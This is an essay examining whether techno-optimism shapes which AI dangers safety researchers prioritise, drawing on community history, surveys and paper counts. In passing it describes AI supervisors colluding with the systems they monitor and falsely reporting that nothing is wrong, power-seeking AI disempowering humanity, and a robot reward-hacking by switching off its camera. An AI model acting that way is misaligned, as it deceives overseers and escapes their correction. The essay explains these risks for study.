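# Does techno-optimism shape which AI dangers safety researchers put first?

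## The charge against AI safety research and what it would take to prove it

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and funders who work mainly on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Many of its founders and early backers were techno-optimists before they began to worry about AI. They believed that technological progress is the main source of human improvement and that people should generally welcome it. Some were also transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Critics connect this history with the dangers that the community now puts first. In their view, people who expect a magnificent technological future come to see human extinction as far worse than any other loss, and they neglect the concentration of power, job losses and surveillance.

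### Two communities

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace it to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good; longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority; and the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The typical recruit they describe is a computer science undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines smarter than humans), follows the online forums and ends up building language models at a technology company. Much of the discussion happens outside universities. Transformer's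 *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who avoided academia's drawbacks this way may also have lost some of its strengths.

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who work mainly on the harms of deployed AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says it grew out of older research on algorithms in society and gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Its two main conferences are FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to gather part of the safety literature from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They collected 3,555 papers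 from the two communities and had a language model score them. About 95% of the papers neither engaged deeply with the other community's positions nor combined the two sets of concerns.

Dividing the debate into two camps is still a simplification. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) lists questions that people answer in many different combinations, including whether AI could kill everyone, how soon it will do most jobs, and whether talk of extinction is good for AI companies. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation, is hard to place in either camp. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) ask for less attention to "longtermist abstractions" but say the organisation takes long-term risks seriously.

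### The dangers in dispute

A failure mode is a distinct way AI could go badly. Extinction is the simplest to define. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, such as one where someone designs a pathogen with AI's help and releases it. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied that scenario, nuclear war, and deliberate tampering with the climate. It judged that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could cause great devastation if people gave it access to critical systems, as The Sociable reported in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

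In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals of their own permanently take control from humans. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the EA movement, argues that people will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals, that such systems may be inclined to seek power, and that they could succeed in disempowering humanity. For example, a laboratory might use AI to supervise its other AI systems. If the supervisors shared the goals of the systems under them, they could tell staff for a year that nothing was wrong, and by the time anyone looked closely, it could be too late to switch the systems off.

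AI takeover and human extinction can each happen without the other. A terrorist's pathogen could kill everyone with no AI in charge, and humans could live on for centuries under AI rule. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory explains that people still group the two together because a system that had gained lasting control could take billions of years to carry out its plans, so the threat of extinction would never end.

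Power concentration is the gathering of economic, political or military power in few hands. In its everyday form, a handful of companies own the computing power that hospitals, newspapers and ministries have to rent. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* treats this as central to AI. The extreme form is AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting, unaccountable power. For example, a president whose army relies on obedient machines no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order. *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, a post on the EA movement's forum, notes that some people regard AI takeover as a form of power concentration too. A count of people who worry about power concentration will therefore depend on whether it includes those who worry about AI takeover.

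Loss of work can mean anything from a worse job to mass unemployment. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) opens with a mild case, a software engineer whose role changed within months as his company adopted an "AI-first approach". As for surveillance, a police force that runs face recognition on street cameras can list everyone who attended a protest without sending an officer.

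These last worries overlap with the more exotic ones. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* links public anxiety about jobs and mass surveillance to what safety researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence over events without any single moment of takeover.

### The four premises

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* states the complaint vividly: present suffering dissolves "into background noise against the rhetoric of existential risk". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power. To become an argument about techno-optimism, the complaint needs four premises:

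1. AI safety researchers hold techno-optimist commitments to an unusual degree.
2. Their attention is skewed toward extinction and AI takeover.
3. The commitments cause the skew.
4. The skew is a mistake.

The word "unusual" in premise 1 requires a comparison. Many engineers, investors and voters like technology, so hopeful remarks from safety researchers would prove little. A survey could put the same questions to safety researchers, other machine-learning researchers and AI ethics researchers. It would support the premise if the safety researchers were clearly more optimistic, and count against it if they were about as optimistic as everyone else in computing. The survey would also have to ask about AI separately from technology in general, since a person can welcome nearly every other technology and still dread AI.

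Premise 2 seems testable by counting papers, grants and survey answers, but the counting is easy to get wrong. Much of what follows explains why.

Premise 3 is the hardest to establish. Even if optimism and fear of extinction went together, the cause could be a selection effect, in which the community attracts people who already hold both beliefs. A better test would compare members who agree about how capable AI will become and how hard it will be to control, but who differ in their enthusiasm for technology. Premise 3 gains support if the enthusiasts rank extinction higher, and loses support if the ranking follows the forecasts regardless of enthusiasm. There is some reason to expect the second result, because *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* identifies the probability that people give to out-of-control AI as arguably the main difference between the two camps. Prunkl and Whittlestone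 (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, add moral disagreements that have no obvious connection to technology, such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to future generations, or more to the worst off.

Establishing premise 4 requires arguments about how likely each danger is, how bad it would be, how many people already work on it and whether more work would help. Facts about the founders' biographies cannot establish it. People sometimes reach true conclusions for poor reasons, so premises 1 to 3 could all hold while the priorities are correct. Premises 2 and 4 could also hold without the other two, in which case the community's priorities would be wrong, but not because of techno-optimism.

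### What counts as AI safety

If AI safety is defined as the study of catastrophic risks, its researchers concentrate on catastrophes for the same reason that cardiologists concentrate on hearts. Much of premise 2 is then true by definition, so it is not evidence for or against bias.

In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue against this definition, which they call the Catastrophic Conception. It holds that the field exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harm from future systems. They contrast it with the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. This second definition covers discrimination, loss of privacy and private concentration of power. They think many safety researchers would accept it if asked, but that the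 field often operates on the first. For example, the stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, is the danger that misaligned AI poses to civilisation.

They argue for the broad definition partly on the grounds that the narrow one fits the research badly. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has no special tie to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. They also argue that a field that looks only at catastrophes ranks some projects low before anyone has asked how much harm those projects would prevent. One objection is that work on catastrophes would suffer under the broad definition. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and could still come first on merit, though they suspect that it would not.

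That suspicion is a smaller version of premise 4, and their argument from definitions does not establish it. They also give little weight to specialisation in the practical argument. A group can study one class of harm without believing that the others matter less, and a narrow remit may help it study that class better.

The broad definition can also settle premise 2 without evidence, but in the opposite direction. Under the Safety Conception, people who study discrimination and surveillance are AI safety researchers, and much of the skew disappears once they are counted. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection holds 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers. Calling them all safety papers would turn a lopsided field into a balanced one, even though no researcher had changed topic.

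In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Their definitions put most work on social bias in language models under "ethics", so they concede that their finding that research on race falls under ethics is "partly true by construction". They therefore look for measures that do not depend on the label. One is the number of safety papers that mention race, which was 8 out of 2,182.

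A research agenda's scope can also exclude a topic for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but also sexual images of children and harm to users' mental health, so its concerns extend well beyond extinction. Neither unemployment nor concentrated power has a heading among its priority areas, and the heading on the economy deals with whether AI agents are reliable. But the agenda covers only technical research, not policy. Since the remedies for unemployment and monopoly are mostly political, that limit would keep both topics at the margins whatever the contributors felt about technology.

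A fairer test of premise 2 would look at how the same researchers treat dangers of similar severity. Lasting dictatorship is a catastrophe by almost any standard, and permanent mass unemployment may well be one, so even someone who cares only about catastrophes has to choose among them. 80,000 Hours lists both extreme power concentration and power-seeking AI among its core problems. If researchers who take both seriously still give nearly all their effort to power-seeking AI, that would be a meaningful result. The test cannot address the complaint about ordinary surveillance and lost wages, because that dispute is about whether a field should organise itself around catastrophe at all.

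### Work, money and stated worry

People's work, grants and public statements can reflect different priorities. Hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement, quoted in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Silva and Oduro recount that Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, once answered a question about biometric surveillance by saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". A reader who knew only such statements would think premise 2 was obviously true.

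The conference papers have quite a different focus. Of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers, 72% concern interpretability, attacks that test a model's defences, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers deal mainly with control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That count probably understates researchers' interest in these topics, because much safety research appears as preprints and blog posts that never reach a conference. We also can't tell what researchers fear from their work on interpretability, because a method that exposes a model's hidden plans might also expose hidden discrimination.

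Grants are another separate source of evidence. The book chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that donors in this area are unusually focused on technical problems rather than social ones. That is a preference about methods, and a funder could hold it while worrying about any of the five failure modes.

A low count from any record needs a baseline for comparison. Silva and Oduro counted 27 of 4,226 AI ethics papers under surveillance and policing, and 949 under privacy, a separate heading. A shortage of surveillance papers among safety researchers would therefore not by itself set them apart from their critics.

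### When a skewed priority is a bias

For this charge, a researcher is biased if something irrelevant to their evidence and stated values moves their priorities away from what those support. Lopsided priorities alone are not a bias. A researcher has a bias if, for example, they think engineered pandemics are the greater danger but keep ranking AI takeover first because colleagues they admire do.

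EA organisations rank charitable causes by importance, by tractability (whether effort would make a difference) and by neglectedness (how little money and work a problem already receives relative to its size). Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) recount in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommended two malaria charities in 2017 because malaria kills many people and bed nets are cheap. A donor who follows that advice may give everything to malaria and nothing to leprosy, but this heavy skew is not a bias if the donor wants to save as many lives as possible and the figures are sound. Prunkl and Whittlestone similarly say they concentrate their own research on the medium- and long-term effects of fairly near-term AI mainly because others have neglected them.

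Under this definition, techno-optimism would be a bias if it distorted a researcher's judgement of the evidence, for instance by making a superintelligent machine seem closer than the facts warrant. But it might also be one of the researcher's stated values. Someone who openly values a vast technological future, and ranks extinction first because it would end that future, is not biased under this definition, because the ranking follows from their stated values. A critic who objects to that ranking has to argue against the value itself.

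## What techno-optimism means and whether safety researchers hold it

A critic who calls safety researchers techno-optimists may have any of four commitments in mind:

1. Technology generally improves human life. This is techno-optimism in the ordinary sense.
2. Humans should use technology to enhance their own bodies and minds. This is transhumanism.
3. Transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is possible and near. This is a forecast.
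4. Transformative AI would bring vast benefits if people could control it. This is a conditional hope.

People who hold one of these commitments often hold others, but they don't have to. A doctor might think vaccines and sewers are the best things that ever happened to humanity and still find brain implants repellent. An economist might agree that a controllable superintelligence would end poverty but think nobody will build one for centuries.

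A reader could accept Vernor Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence without any optimism, and even be appalled by it. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and novelist, predicted that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years. He added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended," and asked whether anyone could avoid this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped found AI safety research, drew the same distinction when he was still an enthusiast. He used "singularity" to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. An older definition of "Singularitarian" covered anyone who promoted the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined the term to mean someone who thinks that creating such an intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end".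 This excludes people who predict a singularity but fear it, whom the older definition might have included.

If critics count the forecast of powerful AI as techno-optimism, premise 1 is easy to support. Most people in the AI safety community accept the forecast in some form, since someone who thought powerful AI was impossible or three centuries away would have little reason to spend a career on its dangers. Critics might answer that people accept the forecast because they are hopeful, but that is a claim about what causes the belief, and it needs its own evidence.

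### From the Extropians to Oxford

The ancestry that critics point to is real, and the people involved documented much of it themselves. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes how Max More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as an opposite of entropy. More's principles for the movement included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and, at first, "spontaneous order", a libertarian idea that he later replaced with "open society". In the mid-1990s, many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the institute's mailing list.

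Bostrom joined the Extropians in the 1990s, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, aiming to make it more academically respectable and open to people of any political view. Bostrom's history of transhumanism also covers James Hughes, whose "democratic transhumanism" gives governments a large role in making new technologies safe and spreading their benefits beyond the rich. So a transhumanist can care a lot about who gains and who loses from technology, although the early Extropians mostly trusted markets to determine this.

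Fear of new machines also goes back a long way in these circles. In 1986 Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about what he called nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule. He expected great benefits from it. That same year, he and Christine Peterson founded an institute to prepare the world for it and work towards its safe use.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, was the first academic home for this mixture of hope and worry. One of his earliest hires was Anders Sandberg, another Extropian. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement. By 2010 the staff had come to think enhancement would matter little in the coming years compared with global catastrophes and AI. Bostrom had begun a book on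 existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It also helped start the blog Overcoming Bias, from which the online forum LessWrong later grew.

Sandberg warns that his history is incomplete and biased, and an institute's own members will naturally remember its change of direction as a reasoned one. The dates are less open to doubt. The institute began with the transhumanist question of how to improve people, and within about six years it was hiring staff to work on the dangers of AI. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who group transhumanism, EA and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, are right about this historical link between transhumanism and work on AI risk.

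### Yudkowsky's enthusiasm and his change of mind

Yudkowsky subscribed to the Extropians' list as a teenager, and he left an unusually full record of what he believed. In November 1996 he told someone whom *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology that human history would end in less than thirty years. In his message, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), he assumed that computers double in power every eighteen months, and that once they do the research themselves, each doubling takes eighteen months of their own time. Since they run twice as fast after each doubling, the waits shrink from eighteen months to nine, then to four and a half, and so on. The waits add up to three years, after which computing power becomes infinite. He put the singularity at about 2025, though he admitted in the same message that the argument was implausible as it stood.

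That year he had decided to devote his life to creating an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass humans. He explains in a later essay, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, that he thought everyone, including himself, needed more intelligence. He also assumed that a superintelligence would necessarily be supremely moral.

By 1997 Yudkowsky thought he could prove that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He reconstructs the proof in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome has the same value, so this possibility can't favour one plan over another and we can ignore it. If life does have a meaning, humans need a superintelligence to find it, because they have argued about it for millennia without success. On this argument, the objection that the superintelligence might wipe out humanity fails, because either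 wiping out humanity is right or nothing is right. The older Yudkowsky finds many holes in the proof. An important one is the assumption that whatever reasons compel an arbitrary mind must be the reasons humans have in mind when they call something right.

*The Plan to Singularity* (1999) was Eliezer Yudkowsky's practical programme for building, by 2010 and preferably by 2005, an AI that could redesign itself. He expected nanotechnology to be the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted AI to arrive first and prevent it. Extinction was therefore already the outcome he most wanted to avoid, and it was the reason he was trying to build AI as fast as possible.

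Critics can also find some support in the plan. Yudkowsky advised supporters to be ready to oppose or evade regulation of AI, and he considered moving the work to Australia or China if American laws became too inconvenient. The plan treats unemployment as a public relations problem in one passage, which lists truck drivers who have lost their jobs alongside politicians and television reporters as people whose reactions the project would have to worry about.

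Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. In *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he told the Extropians that he had once thought a friendly superintelligence would need no additional effort, but now thought it might. He had also moved his date for the singularity from 2025 to 2008. He had become less sure that it would go well and more sure that it would come soon, which illustrates how little the forecast depends on optimism. He still saw no conflict of interest between humanity and the singularity, and he still gave the 150,000 people who die every day as one of his main reasons for wanting it. Around this time he wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an attempt to work out how to design a benevolent machine.

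In late 2002, Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw that they would have killed everyone, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. "In that moment of realization, my childhood technophilia finally broke," he writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He stopped planning to build AI at full speed and began to say that he didn't yet know how to build it. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

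The essay is mostly about Yudkowsky losing his belief that the future was indestructible. "Technophilia" is perhaps the wrong word for this narrower belief. He had accepted that individual people could die and even that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, but he had never felt that the singularity might fail. He could lose that belief without changing his opinion of vaccines or nuclear power.

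His account of the earlier stages is a problem for the critics. *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) describes a childhood in which the heroes were scientists and engineers and the villains were people who had opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines. When he first noticed, in 1997 or 1998, that nanotechnology might cause extinction, he asked himself how he could have missed it. He concluded that he must have been "too emotionally attached to the benefits" and had flinched from the thought. If that is correct, enthusiasm for technology had drawn his attention away from extinction. He also kept his old plan to build AI at once and found a new justification for it, as a biased person would, but the bias was towards complacency.

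Yudkowsky's memoir calls for some caution because he wrote it after changing his views and used his younger self as a bad example to teach readers how to reason. His 1999 plan supports the memoir's main point, since in it he does use the danger from nanotechnology as his argument for haste. But Yudkowsky doubts that technophilia explains very much. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he argues that his love of technology couldn't have led him astray if he had held his own position to the standard of rigour he applied to other people's.

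### Enthusiasts who disagree about AI

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares now want nobody to build superintelligence. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question "Are you anti-technology?" by championing nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them), the enhancement of human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They would also applaud some technologies that hurt bystanders. For example, they think the world was better off for having industrialised, even though coal smoke gave many Londoners lung cancer.

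For them, AI differs from other technologies in who bears the risk. They think an inventor may risk the lives of customers who understand the dangers, but that risking the lives of bystanders is harder to justify, and risking the entire species is harder still, especially when the field is immature and the odds are terrible. This is an extreme case of conditional techno-optimism, which is optimism about most technologies, but about AI only if it can be made safe. They also seem hopeful about what safe AI could achieve. In 2022 Soares and Rob Bensinger published an essay titled *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*.

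So two of the most prominent people to warn of extinction openly hold the first two commitments, and they would probably accept the hope too. That supports premise 1. It also makes "techno-optimist" a poor guide to what someone wants done about AI, as an online reunion of Extropian veterans in January 2026 showed. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Max More argued that *not* using advanced AI carries its own risk, because ageing is already killing everyone and AI could help to stop it. Yudkowsky argued for a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. The reporter is a transhumanist and firmly pro-AI, but both men's positions are well known. Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More also took part, and Vita-More remarked that after knowing each other for decades they still weren't "aligned". Four people are too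 few to generalise from, but their disagreement shows that an Extropian past doesn't determine someone's view of AI.

The investor Marc Andreessen calls himself a techno-optimist. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* with a statement by Yudkowsky's research institute and one by DAIR, a group that works on the present harms of AI. It uses only one text for each camp, so it can't show how much people within a camp disagree. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, and he presents regulation and fear as enemies of progress. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, he also associates people who care about safety, equality or ethics with authoritarianism, and dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists".

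Andreessen therefore has fewer reservations about technology in general than nearly any safety researcher, and his faith in it leads him to reject the fear of AI takeover along with the other worries. If faith in technology were enough to make people worry about extinction, he should be among the most worried. The critics' explanation works only if researchers also hold the pessimistic belief that AI might be impossible to control.

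Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is both hopeful about AI and worried about its risks. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He wrote that he talks so much about risks because they are the obstacle to a very good future for humanity. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), and he said no incident had prompted it.

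A conditional techno-optimist could consistently do both. Amodei seems to agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI would be magnificent if people could control it. They disagree about how likely people are to control it, and about what odds a company may accept on everyone else's behalf. Asking them how much they like technology would not reveal this disagreement. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, so commercial interest may also contribute to his hopes and to his preference for a short delay over a permanent halt.

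Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has no transhumanist past. He spent decades in mainstream university research on neural networks and began speaking publicly about catastrophic risk in 2023. His part in building modern AI doesn't make him unusually optimistic about technology, because any faith it required is shared by thousands of machine-learning researchers who don't have his fears. His case shows that people can arrive at the same worries by accepting the forecast and doubting that anyone can control the result.

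### Evidence about the wider community

The founders' biographies can't establish what later recruits believe. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* makes the boldest claim about the community as a whole. It says that safety researchers and the researchers who make AI more capable share two beliefs: "The long-term goal of humanity should be a technological utopia", and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a human across the board, is the best tool for building it. It says the two groups disagree mainly about how hard alignment will be, and it compares safety researchers to environmentalists who want cleaner coal rather than a replacement for fossil fuels.

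The analogy is good and would explain why people move so easily between safety teams and the companies that build AI. But it rests on a personal impression of the field, not data. It also complicates the word "unusual" in premise 1, because if both groups share the creed, safety researchers stand out from the general public but not from their colleagues in AI. The post does suggest that safety researchers' futurism is "more extreme", which would support the premise if shown to be true.

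AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment, collected some data on the community's values. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 members of the EA movement who don't do technical alignment work. The company recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. To be eligible, alignment researchers needed current grant funding, and EAs had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

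The questionnaire included a standard set of questions about moral values, with a "liberty" scale that measures how much a person values individual freedom, resists government control and supports the right to personal wealth. Scores in both groups were spread around the middle of this scale, but alignment researchers leaned slightly towards liberty and EAs slightly away from it, a statistically significant difference. EAs scored higher on compassion, and both groups placed little value on tradition.

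Techno-optimism is different from valuing liberty, even if one would expect the Extropians to have passed on a taste for liberty. People can hold either without the other. For example, a homesteader who wants no government and no electricity would score high on liberty without being a techno-optimist. The result also comes from comparing alignment researchers with EAs, which isn't the comparison required for premise 1. Programmers in general may value liberty as much as alignment researchers do, in which case the result reflects the kind of people who learn to code.

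The respondents' politics fit the Extropian stereotype poorly. About 55% of the alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 80% of the EAs, and only four of them called themselves conservative. Fewer than 15% of either group had a strong taste for risk, which Oldenburg and Papyshev count among the core values of Andreessen's manifesto. The leaders of alignment organisations included a cluster of extreme optimists, but the questions were about temperament, such as whether a person sees the glass as half full, and someone can be cheerful while expecting very little from technology.

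Men outnumbered women by almost 9 to 1 among the alignment researchers and by about 2 to 1 among the EAs. This matters for premise 1 only if men and women in the field think differently, and AE Studio found some signs that they do. The women were slightly less likely to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, and more likely to want other disciplines involved. These differences are uncertain because the sample included so few women. The ratio may also be changing. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, replied to the survey with its own figures. It had 12 men to each woman among its mentors in the winter of 2023–24, 4 to 1 among the people they taught, and 2.6 to 1 among applicants for the following summer.

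One reader doubted the sample because he had abandoned the questionnaire as too long and suspected that busy senior researchers had done the same, leaving mostly juniors to complete it. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and other well-known organisations. This shows that most respondents weren't hobbyists, but not that they were typical of safety researchers, because the people who respond to a forum post are mostly its regular readers. If LessWrong's regulars are closer to the old transhumanist culture than other safety researchers are, the survey overstates that culture's influence.

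Most of these respondents did not expect AGI within five years, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. But most also rejected the statement that advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Conditional techno-optimists might well give these answers, but so might people who think that AI is moving too fast and that safety work needs capable models to study.

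AE Studio also trained a simple statistical model to predict researchers' opinions from their personality and values. The liberty score was the most useful predictor of their views on a pause. This result doesn't show whether higher scores go with more or less support for a pause, though one would guess that people who dislike government control support it less. It is some evidence that values close to techno-optimism affect what safety researchers want done about AI. The survey doesn't show whether such values also affect which dangers they study, because its questions about research priorities covered technical approaches to alignment, such as interpretability, and not how extinction ranks against dictatorship or unemployment.

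## What research agendas and publications cover

If safety researchers' attention is skewed toward extinction and AI takeover, as premise 2 claims, their research plans and publications should show it. The field's technical agendas show some of this skew, since they contain little about jobs, surveillance or concentrated power. But a 2018 governance agenda from the core of the community named all three, and privacy and discrimination were the leading topics in one count of technical safety papers.

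### Four agendas

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei wrote with five co-authors, set much of the technical programme. It explains five problems with the help of an imaginary cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
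- **Scalable oversight.** The robot can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from occasional answers.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot learned to clean on a factory floor, and its habits are dangerous in an office.

Amodei and his co-authors described these problems as accidents and thought that people could discuss them without invoking extreme scenarios. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace three of them to older fears: side effects to Bostrom's story of a machine that destroys everything to make paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's deceptive AI, and oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. Both descriptions can be right, since a method that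 works on a cleaning robot might be a first step towards one that works on a much cleverer system. Leaving out unemployment was a choice about scope, since the agenda mentions privacy, fairness, abuse and the economic effects of machine learning as related problems for other research.

Two years later, Allan Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Dafoe's opening list of dangers includes lost jobs, inequality, a world market controlled by a few firms, stronger totalitarian states, and a race in which developers sacrifice safety. He also considers how sensors, lie detection and autonomous weapons might make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow. The agenda came from the institute where one would expect a transhumanist heritage to narrow attention, if it did so anywhere, so it is good evidence that people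 at the centre of the community had thought about these dangers. It is weaker evidence that they worked on them, because adding a topic to an agenda takes far less work than studying it.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference of AI researchers. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening in systems once people are using them. Like its 2026 successor, it covers only technical research, so it gives little space to unemployment and monopoly and leaves out a treaty against building superintelligence.

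The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a wider brief. It summarises evidence for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Labour markets and human autonomy have a section each, totalling about twelve pages, compared with about eight for loss of control. Extinction has no section of its own. Most of the other risk sections cover the misuse of AI, for example to commit fraud, manipulate opinion, break into computers or make biological weapons.

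Critics can also find support in this report. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, but Bengio and his colleagues dropped these topics when they narrowed the scope to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities". They say this lets the report complement broader assessments, such as one by a United Nations panel. That division of work is sensible, but critics would have predicted that a safety project that had to shrink would drop harms from AI already in use first. The report also dropped a section on market concentration. The writing group was almost certainly aware of the topic, since it included people known for work on AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment.

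### Who writes with whom

Several teams have counted conference papers to find out what researchers work on. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety (2,874), those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics (2,959), and the remaining 609 as mixed.

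Roytburg and Miller found that, among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same side. That is well above the roughly 50% expected if two groups of about equal size mixed at random. But about half of these repeat authors (2,328 of 4,564) had a mixed publication record. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left them out of the 83.1% figure or assigned each of them to a side, because that figure is exactly consistent with the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if there are only two groups.

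Roytburg and Miller's measurements of distance make the divide look smaller. If each link between co-authors counts as one step, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers are within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each side and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the sides depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that dependence comes from how co-authorship works in general.

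The keywords are a more serious problem for premise 2. The ethics list includes "job automation", "economic displacement", "biometric surveillance" and "power asymmetry", while the safety list includes "existential risk" and "power-seeking". A safety researcher who wrote only about automation would therefore count as an ethics researcher. The study can show that people who use one vocabulary seldom write with people who use the other, but not whether safety researchers neglect jobs.

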